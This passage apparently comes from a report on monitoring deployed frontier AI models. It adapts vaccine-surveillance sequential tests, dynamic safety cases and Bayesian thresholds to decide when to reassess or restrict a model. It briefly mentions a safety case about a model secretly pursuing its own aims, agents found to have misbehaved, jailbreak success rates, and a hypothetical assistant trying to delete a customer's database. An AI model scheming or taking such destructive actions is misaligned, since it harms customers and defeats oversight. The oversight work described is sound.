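Sequential tests need a reasonable number of events. Kulldorff and Silva calculated how often theirs would detect a real increase, here with a minimum of three events:

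| Events expected over the whole period | Rate has doubled | Rate is four times as high | Rate is ten times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 67% | 99% |
| 5 | 51% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A developer that expects only one incident in a model's commercial life would miss a doubling of the incident rate about three times out of four. It needs about 20 expected incidents to detect a doubling reliably, or about five to detect a fourfold increase. Blocked jailbreaks and minor permission errors may be common enough to detect such changes, but successful attacks on companies usually aren't, so investigators should examine each attack separately.

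The test also depends on knowing the normal rate. Schuemie and colleagues applied it to flu vaccinations from 2009 and 2010, using 93 outcomes that the vaccine should not cause, such as a bruised toe. When they compared the rates of these outcomes with those from the previous year, the vaccine often appeared to raise the risk. Correcting this bias made more difference than correcting for repeated tests.

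Changes in record-keeping can cause such errors. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial in which an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. This was probably because the participating health plans had become better at recording seizures. An AI developer whose monitoring has improved could use the bruised-toe method by also counting incidents that the suspected cause couldn't affect. If a new browser tool seems to make the assistant misuse passwords, but misuse has risen equally in sessions without a browser, better detection is a more likely explanation than the tool.

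Old counts can also change. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential tests generally assume earlier data stay fixed. OpenAI discovered in August and September that its agents had misbehaved in June, so a test run in July would have used the wrong count. Developers could wait a few weeks for each month's figures to settle, though that would delay the alarm.

The plan also has to be fixed in advance, which OHDSI (2024), a network of health-data researchers, calls "very inconvenient" in a presentation. A fixed plan may be an advantage for AI developers, since it prevents them from changing the rules once the counts start to look bad. Leite (2018) identified 31 vaccine surveillance systems and found that the test's version for counts was the most common method, used in 44% of cases. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*,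 researchers ran the test monthly and repeated the analysis under different assumptions whenever it raised an alarm. Repeating the analysis this way is a sensible first response for AI developers too.

### Dynamic safety cases

A developer can set the conditions for a review when it writes its safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer that waits until a signal arrives to decide how to treat it may be tempted to explain it away. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, which developers would update as the evidence changes.

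Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that the proposal connects the claims in a safety case to current measurements, called safety performance indicators. Software helps to revise the argument when the system changes. A dynamic safety case for the coding assistant might include these claims:

| Claim | Indicator | Review the claim if |
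|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't complete an attack on a company network | Best test score with any public scaffold | It exceeds 30% |
| Few criminals can afford very long runs | Price of a run with 50 million tokens | It falls below $5 |
| The filters block most harmful requests | Share of weekly test jailbreaks that succeed | It exceeds 2% |
| People supervise the assistant's work | Share of sessions that run for eight hours unattended | It exceeds 10% |

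These limits resemble the conditions that the EU Code asks developers to declare, but the developer continually checks measurements against them. When a measurement crosses its limit, the developer knows which claim in the argument to re-examine and doesn't have to revisit the rest.

Existing safety cases are less precise about when they expire. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months, but named no measurable condition that would end this period sooner. The reviewers recommend that safety cases specify what would trigger a reassessment, such as a jump in capability or new intelligence about threats,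 and that developers update their risk estimates after near misses. They warn that a safety case "degrades silently" without such a process.

Indicators can track only what someone thought to measure, and they can produce many false alarms. If a developer checks 20 indicators every week and each has a 5% chance of crossing its limit by chance, it should expect 52 false alarms a year. It could set limits that are harder to cross, or respond to each crossing with a quick check rather than a full reassessment.

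There is little evidence yet that dynamic safety cases work for frontier models. According to Lee and colleagues, Cârlan's group demonstrated the idea on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. Lee's group studied an AI system that scores bids for government contracts. They compared the system with human reviewers on 200 synthetic bids but didn't test whether indicators could give warning of a new danger.

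### Responding to each kind of signal

A developer can also use the decision rule to decide how quickly to respond. If the coding assistant's $10 million of expected harm would build up evenly over a year, each week of delay costs about $192,000 if the assistant is under-rated. The expected cost of delay is about $11,000 a week when the probability of under-rating is 5.7%, and about $51,000 when it is 26.7%. A developer should respond faster to a signal that harm is already happening, because more of the loss falls in the first few days.

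| Signal | Check first | Suggested deadline | Close the matter if |
|---|---|---|---|
| New elicitation result | Whether the old and new methods faced the same tasks | Sample test in 1 week, full test in 4 | The score stays below the threshold with room for larger budgets |
| Scaffolding advance | Whether it suits the model and adds new tools | Sample test in 2 weeks, full test in 6 | Tests with the new tools show no important gain |
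| Misuse report | Which model and safeguards were involved, and whether the attempt succeeded | Secure the logs in 1 day, try to reproduce it in 3 | The model added little, or a fix works and the logs show no similar cases |
| Near miss | What prevented the harm | Secure the logs in 1 day, try to reproduce it in 7 | The developer has found and fixed the cause, and repeated runs are clean |

Suppose a researcher reports that a larger token budget raised a deployed assistant's score on a hacking test from 20% to 32%, and the capability threshold is 35%. If the researcher used the same tasks and grading for both scores, the result is strong evidence because it concerns the assistant itself. A similar result for a competitor's model would be weaker evidence. If the developer's own test also gives 32%, the rating can stay for now, but a slightly larger budget could take the score over the threshold,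 so the developer should add safeguards or set a date for another test.

After a **scaffolding advance**, the first test can be small. With 50 tasks, a gain of 36 points, like the one Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, would be obvious, but a gain of five points could easily be noise. The small test is therefore enough for a model far below its threshold, while a model five points below needs the full test. If the scaffold adds a new tool, the test also needs new tasks. The deadline is longer than for an elicitation result because other people usually need time to adopt new software, but the developer should shorten it if it sees in its logs that the scaffold is spreading quickly.

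When a developer receives a misuse report, it should block the accounts involved and save the records before interpreting them. It then needs to distinguish a failure of the safeguards from a new capability. If a jailbreak produced nothing beyond what the developer already knew the model could do, a working fix may be enough. If the logs confirm that a novice did something the rating assumed a novice couldn't do, the evidence is far stronger than in the earlier example. A report that is 100 times more likely if the model is under-rated than if it is rated correctly would raise the probability of under-rating from 1% to about 50% and justify an immediate restriction. An anonymous claim on a forum might be only twice as likely, which would raise the probability to just under 2%. That is still enough to justify spending an hour searching the logs.

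The response to a near miss should depend on what prevented the harm. Suppose the assistant tries to delete a customer's database but lacks the necessary permission. If the developer had limited its permissions for this reason, the safeguard worked, although the attempt is still evidence of how likely the assistant is to try such things. If the customer had forgotten to grant full access, only luck prevented the damage, and the developer should respond as though the assistant had deleted the data. After a fix, 300 runs without a failure would show, by the rule of three, only that the failure rate is probably below one in 100 (at 95% confidence). A rate of one in 100 may be acceptable for a task that customers run ten times a year, but not for one they run every minute.

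A developer should also track the combined strength of the signals about each model. Three independent signals, each only 1.5 times as likely to appear for an under-rated model as for a correctly rated one, would raise the probability that the model is under-rated from 1% to 3.3%, enough for a reassessment. If three employees each received one of them and closed it as too weak, nobody would reassess the model. Each closed file should therefore record the signal's estimated strength and which other signals it might overlap with.

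### Are the probabilities just guesses?

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows the prior or the likelihood ratios. Barrett and colleagues considered reporting likelihood ratios for the evidence in DeepMind's safety case, but decided against it because they thought the numbers would be highly subjective and many pieces of evidence overlapped. The main disagreements were also about whether the tests measured the right thing, which a precise-looking ratio can't settle. They instead used five verbal categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence valued the exercise because it made them examine it from different angles, but they didn't find its output directly useful.

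Jackson and colleagues describe similar problems with risk models in general. Small changes in poorly known inputs can reverse a conclusion, and most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection.

The objection is much more damaging for restrictions than for reassessments. Suppose the developer can say only that the prior is between 0.5% and 2% and that each signal is three to ten times as likely when a model is under-rated as when it isn't. After one signal, the probability that the model is under-rated is between 1.5% and 17%. Nearly all of that range is above the 2% threshold for reassessment, so the developer should reassess the model without waiting for better numbers. After two independent signals, the range is 4% to 67%,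 which extends far to both sides of the 20% threshold for restriction, so the rule doesn't settle whether to restrict the model. The developer should finish the reassessment as fast as possible and meanwhile take milder steps that it can easily reverse, such as closer monitoring or a filter on the riskiest requests.

A developer, perhaps working with other companies, could also get better numbers by retesting 100 released models chosen at random. If two turned out to be under-rated, the best estimate of the prior would be 2%, with a plausible range from about 0.2% to 7%. The retests would also show how often each kind of signal had appeared for correctly rated models. Until then, developers can have several people estimate the numbers separately and check whether their estimates lead to the same decision. Jackson and colleagues note that risk models can give different estimates of harm and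 still rank the same measure as the most effective at reducing it.

A developer that refuses to state a probability still acts on a guess. If it leaves a model alone after two signals, it is acting as though the probability were below its threshold, and outsiders have no figure to dispute.

### Can developers choose costs that suit them?

A developer that doesn't want to restrict its model can exaggerate the cost. If the coding assistant's developer claimed that the restriction would cost $5 million rather than $2 million, the threshold would rise from 20% to 50%, and two signals would no longer be enough.

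A developer could honestly reach a bad decision by counting only its own money. Suppose the $2 million is all lost profit, and the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm its model might cause. For the developer, the restriction would cost $2 million and avoid a loss of $1 million. C / L is then 200%, so the developer wouldn't restrict the model even if it was certain that the model was under-rated. Lost profit is also a poor measure of the cost to society. If customers switch to an equally good competitor for two weeks, the developer loses money but its customers lose very little.

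The calculation should therefore include harm to everybody, and the developer shouldn't be the only one to estimate it. A regulator could publish standard values for the harms it cares about most, such as a successful attack on a hospital network, and require developers to use them. Developers know more about what their customers would lose under a restriction, so they could supply that figure when they release the model, before they know which decision it will affect. They could revise it later, but would have to explain why.

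Outside reviewers can check the figures. Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to form their own view of how serious the possible harm is before comparing it with the developer's. They also recommend that reviewers consider the remaining risk before reading the developer's estimate, so that it doesn't influence them. Participants in Jackson's workshop said that an organisation shouldn't audit a developer to which it also sells services.

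Such a review is far too slow for responding to a misuse report. The six members of Barrett's team each spent about one day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case, or roughly four months of full-time work for one person. It is more practical for reviewers to examine the cost figures and thresholds once, when the developer releases the model, and later check whether the developer followed them.
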